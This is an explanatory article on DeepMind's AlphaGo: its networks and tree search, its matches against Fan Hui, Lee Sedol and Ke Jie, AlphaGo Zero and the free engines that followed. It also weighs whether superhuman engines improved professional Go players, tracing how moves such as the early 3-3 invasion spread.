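# AlphaGo's victories over Go champions, and whether they made human players better or obsolete

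## How did AlphaGo work, and whom did it beat?

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, a two-player board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, developed it. Between October 2015 and May 2017, successive versions beat the European champion Fan Hui, the South Korean star Lee Sedol, many professionals online and finally Ke Jie of China, then the highest-rated human player. Specialists had thought that a program's first win over a professional was at least ten years away. DeepMind then withdrew AlphaGo from competition but published its methods, which other programmers used to write free programs stronger than any human. Professionals have trained with such programs ever since. Some observers take this as proof that a superhuman machine can make human experts better. Others think that players merely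 copy the programs' openings, or that the programs have made playing pointless.

### The game

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but a player can capture an opposing stone, or a connected group of them, by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Players gain control by surrounding empty points, which then count as their territory. (Under the Chinese rules, which DeepMind used, a player's own stones on the board count too.) More than 40 million people play Go, according to *AlphaGo*, the blog post by Silver and Hassabis (2016) that announced the program.

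A game of Go has roughly three phases. In the opening, the players stake out the corners and sides, where enclosing an area takes the fewest stones. Much of the corner play follows joseki, established local sequences that players regard as fair to both sides and that professionals spend years learning. In the middle game, as their loose frameworks meet, the players invade and attack each other's groups. In the endgame, they settle the last borders, with each move usually worth a few points.

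Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points known as komi. Komi was 7.5 points in the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and the half point rules out a draw. A weaker player can also receive handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play starts.

Amateurs climb through kyu grades and then dan grades. National associations award professionals ranks on a separate scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan. A 9 dan can be well past their best, so rank alone does not show who is strongest in a given year. Comparing current strength requires a rating computed from results, usually on a version of the Elo scale, where a player 200 points ahead is expected to win about 75 games in 100.

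### Why search alone had failed

An engine is a program that plays Go (or chess, or its Japanese relative shogi) and evaluates positions. The obvious way to build one is to have it list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then choose the branch that ends best. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo, estimates the number of possible sequences as roughly *b* to the power *d*, where *b* is the number of legal moves in a position and *d* is the length of the game in moves. For chess, *b* is about 35 and *d* about 80, which gives about 10^123 sequences. For Go, *b* is about 250 and *d* about 150, which gives about 10^360.

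No computer can search chess or Go to the end. Chess engines instead look a number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula based largely on the pieces still on the board. IBM's Deep Blue used a handcrafted formula of this kind when it beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody found one for Go, because all stones are alike and whether a group is strong or doomed can depend on stones at the far side of the board and on fights that have not started. Many researchers believed that a usable formula for Go was out of reach.

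Before AlphaGo, the best substitute for judging a position was to finish the game from there many times with quick, partly random moves and count how often each side won. Each of these simulated games is called a rollout. Monte Carlo tree search combines rollouts with a tree of possible moves that grows fastest where the results are good. With this method, the leading commercial engines, Crazy Stone and Zen, reached strong amateur level (6 dan on KGS, an online Go server), but they had beaten 9-dan professionals only with four or five handicap stones.

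### Two networks and a tree search

AlphaGo kept the tree search but used one deep neural network to choose which moves to examine and another to judge who was ahead. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with millions of numbers that are adjusted during training on examples.

The policy network proposes moves by assigning a probability to every legal move in a given board position. Silver and colleagues first trained it to imitate people, using nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games between KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan. On positions not used in training, it picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program.

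Imitation trained the policy network to play like a human, but DeepMind wanted it to win, so the second stage was self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions. After each batch of games, the training procedure made the winners' moves more probable and the losers' moves less probable. The improved network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80 per cent of games. It also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

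The training signal in these games was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Training on this signal favors a nearly certain win by half a point over a likely win by twenty. This is why AlphaGo often played moves late in the game that looked slack to professionals, and why a narrow final score is weak evidence of how close the game was.

The value network judges positions. The researchers first trained one on complete human games, but it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The network's output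 runs from −1 to +1 and converts directly into a win rate, which is an engine's estimate of a side's chance of winning from a given position. An output of 0 means a win rate of 50 per cent, and −0.8 means 10 per cent, the level below which the 2015 version resigned.

The tree search joins the parts. To choose one move, AlphaGo runs a great many simulations, each in four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it walks down the tree of moves examined so far. At each branch it takes the move with the highest *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* the number of earlier visits to it.
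2. When it arrives at the edge of the tree, it adds the new position, and the policy network supplies the probabilities for the moves from there.
3. It evaluates the new position twice, with the value network (*v*) and with one fast rollout to the end of the game (*z*), and combines the two as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, a plain average.
4. It carries the result back up the tree and updates *Q* and *N* for every move on the path.

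When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Early visits go mostly to moves a strong human would consider, because *P* dominates the bonus. As *N* grows, the bonus shrinks, and visits go to the moves that have produced good results. A move that hardly any human would consider starts with a tiny bonus, but AlphaGo can still choose it if the few simulations that try it turn out well.

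The search played better when *P* came from the policy network trained to imitate human games than when it came from the stronger, self-trained one. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because people consider several promising moves, which suits a search, while self-play pushes the network towards a single best move. The older technique of rollouts also helped. The version that averaged *v* and *z* won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that used only one of them.

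This engine, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving that program four handicap stones.

### Fan Hui, October 2015

Fan Hui, a Chinese-born 2-dan professional living in France, had won the European championship three years running. He played AlphaGo behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. The formal match had five games without handicap. Each player had one hour per game, then 30 seconds per move, and could exceed the 30-second limit twice. AlphaGo won 5–0, once by 2.5 points and four times by resignation. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before.

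The two sides also played five informal games with no main time, only the 30-second countdown, and Fan Hui won two of them. They had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, so the correct score is 5–0. Still, AlphaGo's eight wins in ten games are a better guide to its strength that autumn, when it was clearly stronger than a 2-dan professional but some way from unbeatable. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account by the online Go school Go Magic, reports that today's engines rate Fan Hui's play above AlphaGo's in parts of the middle game, which supports that reading.

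### Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent than Fan Hui. He was 33 years old and ranked 9 dan, had won 18 international titles, and was known for drawing opponents into complicated fights. He had looked at AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and "thought it would be an easy victory," he recalled in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024).

But the program had changed in the meantime, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 *Nature* paper. The networks were larger and had trained for longer. The value network now learned from games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself, and DeepMind had repeated that cycle several times. The program also ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own neural-network chips, instead of 176 graphics processors. In DeepMind's internal tests, the new version was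 rated about 600 Elo points above the old one, which corresponds to winning roughly 97 games in 100.

The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, set out the terms in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016): five even games under Chinese rules, komi of 7.5 points, two hours per player followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds, and a prize of one million dollars. AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. All five games ended in resignation.

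People watching often could not tell who was ahead. Hassabis described the first game as neck and neck throughout, but Go Magic reports that analysis with later engines shows AlphaGo in a comfortable position from very early on. After the fifth game, Michael Redmond, the American professional who had commented on the whole match in English, still found it hard to say when either side had led.

Two moves from the match became famous. The first is move 37 of game 2, which AlphaGo played with Black. Lee had just put a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, and AlphaGo answered diagonally above it, on the fifth line. This is called a shoulder hit, and players usually use it to press a low stone down towards the edge, where there is little territory. Against a stone on the fourth line, it appeared to give White too much territory along the side in return for influence in the centre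 that Black might never turn into points. Commentators first took it for a mistake. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. The policy network produces estimates of this kind because it was first trained to imitate human players. Imitation alone would not have led AlphaGo to play the move; its search had to visit it more often than any move a human would have preferred.

How much the move contributed to the win is less clear. Hassabis (2026) called it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond*, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. An Younggil, a professional player who reviewed the game at the time, admired the move but called Lee's answer exquisite, and thought control passed back and forth several times before the endgame.

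The second is Lee's move 78 in game 4. AlphaGo, again Black, had built a large sphere of influence at the top and centre and was ahead by about ten points. Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the middle of it, exposing several weaknesses in Black's position at once. Google gave this move the same odds of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79 but still estimated its win rate at about 70 per cent. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, and a run of poor moves followed. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

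Before any analysis from DeepMind was available, the commentator David Ormerod offered an explanation that fits AlphaGo's method well: a tree search spends few simulations on lines that look improbable, so it can miss a strong one. The Chinese professional Gu Li called move 78 divine, but Go Magic reports that, according to analysis with stronger engines, the move should not have worked and Black was still comfortably winning after it. The move exposed a weakness in that particular version of AlphaGo, which helped Lee more in that position than a sound move would have.

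### Was Lee the strongest player in the world?

Lee was not the top-rated player when he faced AlphaGo, although many reports of the match introduced him as the world's best. Tobe (2016), in *Google’s Go-playing AI system beat Korean grand master*, wrote that he was "rated as the world's best Go player". The website Go Ratings ranks professionals by a statistical model of their results. Lee lost first place there to Park Junghwan around September 2011, and Ke Jie took it around August 2014, according to the forum user emeraldemon in *Park Junghwan is The Best*. Ke Jie was thus first in January 2016, two months before the match in Seoul. He was still first that July, when AlphaGo replaced him, as The Jakarta Post (2016) reported.

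Ke Jie had also just beaten Lee 3–2 in the final of the MLily Cup, an international tournament, winning the deciding game by 1.5 points on 5 January 2016, according to the game records at Go4Go, a database of professional games. The close result places Lee near the top of the game, but not first. DeepMind described Lee more carefully than the press did, as the top player "of the past decade".

### Sixty games online, and Ke Jie

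After the Seoul match, a new version of AlphaGo played 60 games against leading professionals on Asian Go servers between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, and won them all. It played anonymously, through an account that soon took the name Master. These were casual games without the preparation or thinking time of a title match, so a few losses would have proved little either way, but 60 straight wins against such strong players are hard to attribute to rushed play.

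The formal test came at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China, which also included team and pair games. Ke Jie played three games against AlphaGo Master, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017, and lost all three. AlphaGo won the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Such a narrow win is unremarkable for an engine that maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin. Ke Jie resigned the other two games after 155 and 209 moves.

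Silver and colleagues later rated all the versions in games against one another, at five seconds a move. The table shows those ratings alongside the results against people.

| Version | Human opponents | Score | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 5–9 October 2015 | 5–0 | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 9–15 March 2016 | 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
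| AlphaGo Master | Professionals online, 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | 60–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, 23–27 May 2017 | 3–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None in public | – | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The ratings come from games between programs, so they are a poor guide to the rating gap between any version and a human. They do show how quickly AlphaGo improved. The version that Lee beat once was rated more than 1,100 points below the one that Ke Jie played fourteen months later.

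### AlphaGo Zero and the free engines

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after Wuzhen. The 2017 *Nature* paper described DeepMind's last Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

Zero has one network in place of two. For a position it puts out both a list of move probabilities, **p**, and an estimate of the winner, *v*. Training starts from random numbers, so the first games are nonsense. In every position the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and the visit counts give a second list of move probabilities, **π**. This second list is usually much better than the first, because the search has looked ahead. When the game is over, the winner, *z*, is known. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

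(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the moves it favours before searching towards those the search found. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target, and the cycle repeats. The search uses no rollouts. The program started with the rules, the scoring method and the fact that rotating or mirroring the board leaves a Go position the same. It had no openings, joseki or advice on what a good move looks like.

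After 36 hours of training, Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, when Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself, DeepMind matched it against that version under the time limits used in Seoul, and Zero won 100–0. A second, larger Zero trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than Zero did, but Zero was beating it within a day of training. Zero was therefore playing well and differently from humans, though their play still had much in common. During training, Zero discovered several joseki that professionals use and favoured some of them for a time before moving on to previously unknown variations. It was late to learn ladders, the long zigzag capturing sequences that human beginners meet in their first lessons.

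Professionals could make little direct use of AlphaGo to check their own games. Redmond had said at the end of the Seoul match that it could be a huge study tool once professionals had it at home, but DeepMind never released the program. In December 2017, DeepMind instead released a teaching tool that gave AlphaGo Master's win rates for about 6,000 openings drawn from 230,000 human games. Players could look up positions in the tool but could not enter new ones.

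Other programmers used the published papers to build similar programs. Leela Zero, which the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in late 2017, is an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero. Volunteers supplied the computing power by running self-play games on their own machines. KataGo, which the American programmer David Wu released in 2019, follows the same basic method but needs far less computation to train, and it estimates the score in points as well as the win rate. Both programs are free. A player can run either one on a home computer, enter any position, and see within seconds which moves a superhuman engine rates highest and how much each of the others would lower the win rate.

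## What does the claim that AlphaGo augmented players say?

Once professionals could run a superhuman engine at home, many people began to say that AlphaGo had augmented Go players. They mean that a machine far stronger than any human made the experts better without replacing them. Professionals studied AlphaGo's games after it beat them and trained with its free successors, and their own moves improved. A decade later, people still play Go for a living, and others still watch them.

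Everyone accepts that AlphaGo won and that professionals train with engines. They disagree about how much the players improved, whether engines were the cause, and what exactly has survived of human Go.

### Who makes the argument

DeepMind made a version of this claim days after the Seoul match, before anyone knew how players would respond. In a post published by Google, it said that Lee Sedol and the AlphaGo team had pushed each other toward new ideas, and that everyone would benefit in the long run. A year later, in *Innovations of AlphaGo* on DeepMind's blog, Baker and Fan (2017) wrote that players of all levels were trying new moves and re-evaluating centuries of inherited knowledge. (Fan is Fan Hui, AlphaGo's first professional opponent.) They quoted the world champion Zhou Ruiyang, who said AlphaGo's play made professionals feel freer. When DeepMind announced the program's retirement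 from competition in Google's *AlphaGo's next move* (2017), it called AlphaGo "more than a competitor" and described the program as a tool that inspired players to try new strategies.

These early statements are about ideas, and DeepMind offered no measurement of whether anyone had become a stronger player. Ten years after the match, Hassabis said little more about players. He credited AlphaGo with finding entirely new strategies, then described its influence on work in protein structures, mathematics and algorithm design.

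The evidence that players improved came from outside the company. Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves by professionals and found that the players made better decisions after superhuman engines arrived. They claimed only that engines "may have" prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore new moves, which "may have" improved their decisions.

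In Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project and had no part in the study, said the result suggested that humans would build on such discoveries "to massively increase their potential". In the same article, the computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu applied the idea to medicine, where a program that flags a suspicious scan could lead a doctor to look more closely and so become a better doctor.

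The essayist Henrik Karlsson brought the finding to many more readers. In his account, professionals had stopped improving for decades until AlphaGo forced them to abandon weak rules of thumb. He wrote that superhuman systems can "prove something is possible and lift people up", and compared the change to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did. Karlsson did not claim that players were keeping up with the engines, or that AI would spare other occupations. He withdrew his claim that the weakest professionals now outplayed the strongest of the past after a reader pointed out that he had misread a graph.

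The comparison with Bannister fits the evidence poorly. If players had improved because they saw that better Go was possible, they should have started improving soon after the Seoul match. Karlsson himself reports that the improvement began about 18 months after AlphaGo, around the release of Leela Zero. That timing suggests that players needed an engine to train with, not just a demonstration.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, defended the claim more recently, in a 2026 interview with Frank Lantz in *go lives*. Morse can now form a theory about a position, test it on KataGo and refine it. Before, he would have had to travel to Asia to ask enough strong players. He thinks engines have mostly been good for Go, as long as people ask them questions before looking at the answers. His main exception is cheating, which he calls very common online.

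### Four claims in one word

"Augmented" covers at least four claims in these accounts, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill claim | Humans playing unaided now play better because of engines | Better moves in games without engine help, beginning when players gained access to engines and continuing beyond memorised openings | No improvement, or improvement that has another cause or ends where memorised moves end |
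| Knowledge claim | Engines enlarged what humans know and invent in Go | New ideas that players can explain, adapt to unfamiliar positions and develop further | Players who can reproduce a move but cannot tell when it works, or who produce fewer ideas of their own |
| Partnership claim | A human and an engine together play better than the engine alone | Teams that win more than half their games against the same engine, with equal hardware and time | Teams that only match the engine, or lose to it |
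| Livelihood claim | Human Go keeps its players, income, audience and point although engines are stronger | Steady or growing numbers of players, prize money and viewers, and players who find the game worth playing | Losses in any of these that engines caused, including players who quit because the game has lost its meaning |

Tournament results are a poor test of whether AlphaGo made players more skilled. Ratings compare players only with one another, so if all professionals improved equally, no rating would change. People often cite Fan Hui first as a player whom AlphaGo improved, because his world ranking rose sharply after he played it. His rivals had not had such an opponent, so his rise is suggestive, but it is only one player's record. The same problem affects a line in The Asia Business Daily's *10 Years Since the 'Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo Moment'*, "Those Who Master AI Become Unbeatable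 Champions", which could be true even if the average professional had learned nothing.

Shin and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the moves themselves. But a move scores well if the engine would have played it, whether the player worked it out or remembered it. This leaves open the memorisation hypothesis, that the measured improvement comes from copying engine moves without understanding them. If that is right, the improvement is still real, because a remembered good move helps to win the game. It is narrower than most people would expect from the word "augmented", though, because the benefit ends as soon as the opponent leaves the remembered sequence.

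An average can also hide who improved. In 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, Lee Sedol says that engines have widened the gap between players because those at the top use them best. Michelle Kim's MIT Technology Review feature, *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), reports instead that engines have narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings. Both could be right if the gap has narrowed in the opening but widened later in the game.

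The spread of a new move is weak evidence for the knowledge claim, since players can adopt a move that none of them understands. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, told Michelle Kim that top players can emulate engines but have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engines' moves. A better test is to change the surrounding stones slightly and ask the player whether the move still works and why.

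People often blur the partnership claim by using "partner" loosely. When Lee wrote in 2024 that humans can partner with AI, he was expressing general optimism about technology and made no claim about how strong a human-AI team would be at Go. DeepMind came closer at the Wuzhen summit with a game of Pair Go, in which two professionals each alternated moves with an AlphaGo teammate. Google presented the event as a sign of AI's potential to help people generate new insights. The game could not test the partnership claim because the two teams played each other and neither faced AlphaGo on its own.

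As a more promising sign, Morse mentions that Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, has sometimes called a KataGo recommendation a mistake when commenting on his own games. Even if he is right in those cases, a human partner strengthens the engine only if overruling it correctly gains more than overruling it wrongly loses.

The livelihood claim covers both things anyone can count, such as prize money, and whether players still find the work worth doing. The main evidence for the latter is what players report, and a rise in prize money would not settle it.

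### How the claims come apart

Lee accepts much of the skill claim. The Korean reporter 장 (2026) writes in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* that Lee told a conference in Seoul in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly human ability rises as people study and understand AI. Lee added that Shin Jin-seo was now so far above him that Lee would need handicap stones to play him. The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI* reports that Lee grants in his memoir that AlphaGo found innovative moves that convention had kept human players from finding. Yet he told Michelle Kim that his reason for playing had vanished. Other players could likewise become stronger by training with engines but care less about the result.

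A person can find Go worth playing without wanting to make it a profession. In *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, a 2024 article in The Asia Business Daily, Lee says that if he were born again he could learn Go and enjoy it, but might not turn professional.

By the measure that Shin and colleagues used, the quality of professionals' decisions stayed roughly level from 1950 until the engines arrived. Go supported professionals throughout those decades, so the audience evidently did not require each generation to play better than the last. A healthy profession today would therefore not show that its members have improved.

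A player's skill can also grow faster than the knowledge they can teach. Kim Chae-young, one of the world's leading female players, told Michelle Kim that learning from an engine is more about developing an intuition than reasoning through each move. A player with better intuition will choose better moves but may have little to teach others.

### Why the ban on engines matters

Tournament rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game, and an engine such as KataGo cannot enter a human championship, however strong it becomes. Most workers have no such protection. A hospital pays for accurate readings of scans, so if a program could provide them more accurately and cheaply than a radiologist, the hospital would have a reason to employ fewer radiologists. A Go tournament, by contrast, sells a contest between people. The Korean commentator Park Jeong-sang told Michelle Kim that games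 between engines are not much fun for fans because they are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting.

The survival of professional Go is therefore good evidence that people want to watch other people play, but weak evidence about how well they play. Running also survived as a sport after the car was invented, and that isn't evidence that cars made runners faster.

The rule cannot make sponsors pay or fans watch, and it does not stop an engine from taking over work that professionals do away from the tournament board. Morse, for example, asks KataGo questions that he would once have asked a stronger player. The rule also cannot stop a player from quitting. Lee calls himself the first person to lose a job to AI, according to *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (연, 2026), but no engine took his place. He retired because the work had lost its meaning for him.

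The ban helps in testing the skill claim, because the games of players who obey it show what they can do without a program. Karlsson notes that the games in the study came from in-person tournaments with precautions against cheating, which makes them far better evidence than games played online. But the ban also limits what Go can show about other work. The doctor in Kantarcioglu's example has the program's help while reading the scan, and doing well with that help doesn't show whether the doctor has become better at reading scans alone.

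### The case against

Lee Sedol, who learned Go as an art, holds that a player who copies moves from an answer key is no longer making art. Better moves cannot answer this objection, because as professionals follow an engine more closely, their moves will score higher in its evaluation and Lee's description will fit them better.

The best reply to the answer-sheet view of Go is that no human knows all the answers. Players can memorise engine openings, but the middle game has too many possibilities to memorise, so they have to rely on their own judgement. Morse calls the answer-sheet view the most toxic way to see Go, because it turns an exploration by two players into a search for something neither can find. This reply works well for an amateur who plays for pleasure. It is less helpful to a professional like Lee, who wanted to show others a new way to play, because an engine may have already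 found it. Shin Jin-seo, in much the same position, reached a different conclusion and told Michelle Kim that AI "gives me a reason to keep improving". Measuring moves can't resolve their disagreement, which is about what makes a game worth playing.

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a Go teacher who denies that players have become stronger in any meaningful way, argues that people who lean on engines give up their part in the game while still feeling in control of it. If so, players' confidence that they have learned something is poor evidence that they have. A move can look obvious once an engine has shown it, even to someone who would never have found it. In The Asia Business Daily's *A Decade After AlphaGo... Lee Sedol and Lee Changho*, the Korean champion Lee Changho similarly distinguishes seeing an answer from understanding the path that leads to it. Only a player's unaided moves, in positions the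 player could not have prepared, can show which of these the player has done.

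## How did professionals take up the machines' moves?

Before AlphaGo, professionals learned new moves from one another by replaying tournament games and meeting to work out what a surprising move had achieved. For more than a year after the Seoul match, they studied AlphaGo in much the same way, because DeepMind published some of its games but nobody outside the company could use the program to analyse a position. Free engines then let every player test any move at home. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes the result as a complete change in how professionals study, from discussing moves with other players to being tutored by an engine.

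### Studying the game records

A game record shows only the moves played, so a reader cannot tell how AlphaGo would have answered a different reply or whether its second choice was nearly as good. Even top players had to guess. In DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on games the program played against itself, the commentator asked Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two of China's strongest professionals, why Black approached a corner before setting up a standard opening. They told him that the exchange was unusual but lost nothing, which did not explain what Black gained from it.

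Professionals had long regarded a shoulder hit on the fifth line as bad play, but within months of AlphaGo's move 37 they were experimenting with early fifth-line plays, according to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), an essay on how signs change their meaning. In a 2020 interview excerpted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver called the move "part of Go knowledge now".

Two larger sets of game records followed. The first was Master's 60 online games from around New Year 2017, and the second was 50 games AlphaGo played against itself, which Google began releasing in late May at ten a day. The move that most changed professional practice appeared in both sets.

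### The 3-3 invasion

Go players name a point near a corner by its distance from the two edges. The 4-4 point, or star point, is a common place for a first stone in a corner. A stone there works towards both sides but leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The defender blocks on one side and the invader extends along the other. After a few more moves, the invader has a small territory in the corner and the defender has a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

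Teachers had warned against invading the corner early, because they thought the defender's outside wall was worth far more than the corner. Lin recalls in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (2017) that other players would have ridiculed an invasion under a lone star stone. The accepted way to challenge such a stone was an approach move, a stone placed nearby on the outside. Players fell back on invading when the defender already had stones along both sides and neither approach looked good.

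Professionals did make an exception for one particular opening, against which they had been invading at 3-3 since early 2013, according to the forum user moyoaji (2014) in *Low Chinese*. So the invasion predates AlphaGo, but AlphaGo played it much earlier in the game, under a star stone with no support, and stopped the usual sequence before the end.

The textbook sequence ends with two moves by the invader along the second line, and the defender answers each by strengthening the wall. Players who had learned the joseki added these exchanges automatically because they make the corner safe. AlphaGo left them out. Baker and Fan explain that the corner is slightly less secure without them, but the invader can still protect it by escaping along the side or by finishing the joseki later, and the opponent can't prevent both. Meanwhile, the defender has a weaker wall, and the invader can play the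 next move in front of it.

AlphaGo's way of evaluating a position helps explain why its moves differed from the old teaching. Its value network gives one win rate for the whole board, with no separate credit for a wall. A wall raises that number only to the extent that similar positions led to wins in training. Early in the game, the invader has time to limit the wall's usefulness, and a wall with no room to make territory can come under attack.

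AlphaGo played the invasion without explaining it, and the Chinese professional Li Zhe proposed a reason. According to Lin, Li Zhe believes the invasion takes away the star stone's base, the space in the corner where it could have made a living group, while an ordinary approach move puts too little pressure on the stone. He demonstrated the idea by invading at move 7 and then treating his opponent's wall as a target.

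By the spring of 2017, as the games that Lin describes show, professionals were invading much earlier in the game than Master had:

| Date | Invader | Opponent | Move number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around New Year 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Kim Jiseok | 19 |
| Around New Year 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Gu Zihao | 29 |
| 27 April 2017 | Li Zhe | Li Xuanhao | 7 |
| 16 May 2017 | Ke Jie | Li Qincheng | 6 |

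Ke Jie used the invasion in almost every official game he played in the weeks after Li Zhe's demonstration. He had a winning streak that ended in a game where he did not invade. The streak is poor evidence for the move, since the world's top-rated player could have had one with other openings too. Ke Jie and Li Qincheng were both playing the invasion in official games before they had worked it out. Lin points out that they both missed the right moment for an important exchange, and he attributes this to their inexperience with the shape.

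The self-play games gave professionals many more examples of early 3-3 invasions. In the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Michael Redmond counted such invasions in two of the 60 Master games but about 40 in the 50 self-play games. An American Go Association columnist later reported that they had become common in any professional tournament, and that players including Ke Jie had invaded within Black's first three moves. A year before, the columnist wrote, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who tried it.

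Ke Jie was therefore using the invasion regularly about four months after Master's games and five months before Leela Zero appeared. Game records alone were enough to spread a new move, but this doesn't show whether they were enough to improve anyone's play.

Another of AlphaGo's early novelties also placed little value on walls. In the Magic Sword, a complicated family of joseki, one player usually takes the corner and the other takes the side. AlphaGo often let its opponent shut it in, in return for more territory, and then approached the opponent's wall from outside. Baker and Fan thought most players would never have considered this line. Kim Jiseok, who had faced the 3-3 invasion against Master, played AlphaGo's line in a tournament game and won.

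### From records to engines

It is unclear when professionals first had a superhuman engine at home. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) dates this to February 2017, when Gian-Carlo Pascutto updated his older engine, Leela, with AlphaGo's deep-learning methods, and describes the updated Leela as at least as good as the best human. That date may be too early. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* put Pascutto's next engine, Leela Zero, at "mid-strong pro level" as of March 2018, and treated an earlier version's even-game win over the 4-dan professional Hajin Lee as a milestone. If Leela had been stronger than every human since February 2017, that win would hardly have been worth mentioning. Sometime between late 2017 and 2018 is a safer estimate, and the uncertainty affects any comparison of professionals' play before and after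 engines arrived.

Players could use the free engines to investigate questions that game records left open. Shin, Kim and Kim note that players could now see the engine's planned reply to any alternative move, as well as the win rates. For example, Lizzie, a free interface for Leela Zero, marks each candidate move on the board with its win rate and shows the continuation the engine predicts. A player who wondered why an engine had not captured a stone could capture it on the screen and see what happened next. Choi, Kim and colleagues report that both the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) and the South Korean national team trained with Leela Zero.

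Choi, Kim and colleagues compared Google searches for AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017 and found that China scored 100 on the index, South Korea 97 and Japan only 5. They take this as a sign that Japanese professionals adopted engines more slowly. But searches mostly measure the public's curiosity, and AlphaGo had played its big matches in China and South Korea.

KataGo, which followed in 2019, addressed a weakness of the win rate as a teaching tool. When a player is far ahead, with a win rate of 98 per cent, a careless move that loses five points may hardly change the win rate. In a very close endgame, a one-point mistake can turn a nearly certain win into a loss. KataGo's score estimate shows how many points each mistake loses, and professionals already count in points. It also estimates who will end up owning each intersection on the board. If a player thinks a framework is nearly territory and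 KataGo assigns most of it to the opponent, the player can at least see which area to examine.

By 2019 the new corner sequences were routine. A contributor to the Online Go Server's forum compiled *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* from professional games played between January and 21 November of that year. Variations of the 3-3 invasion fill the first four places. The most common appeared about once every three games and the next about once every four, and nothing else on the list comes close to these two. The frequencies should not be added together, because a game has four corners and can include both sequences. The compiler also warns that repeated and reordered sequences make the counts slightly inexact. The list settles Lin's 2017 question of whether the star point might turn out to be a bad first move. Professionals evidently kept playing there, since the 3-3 invasion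 is played against a stone on the star point.

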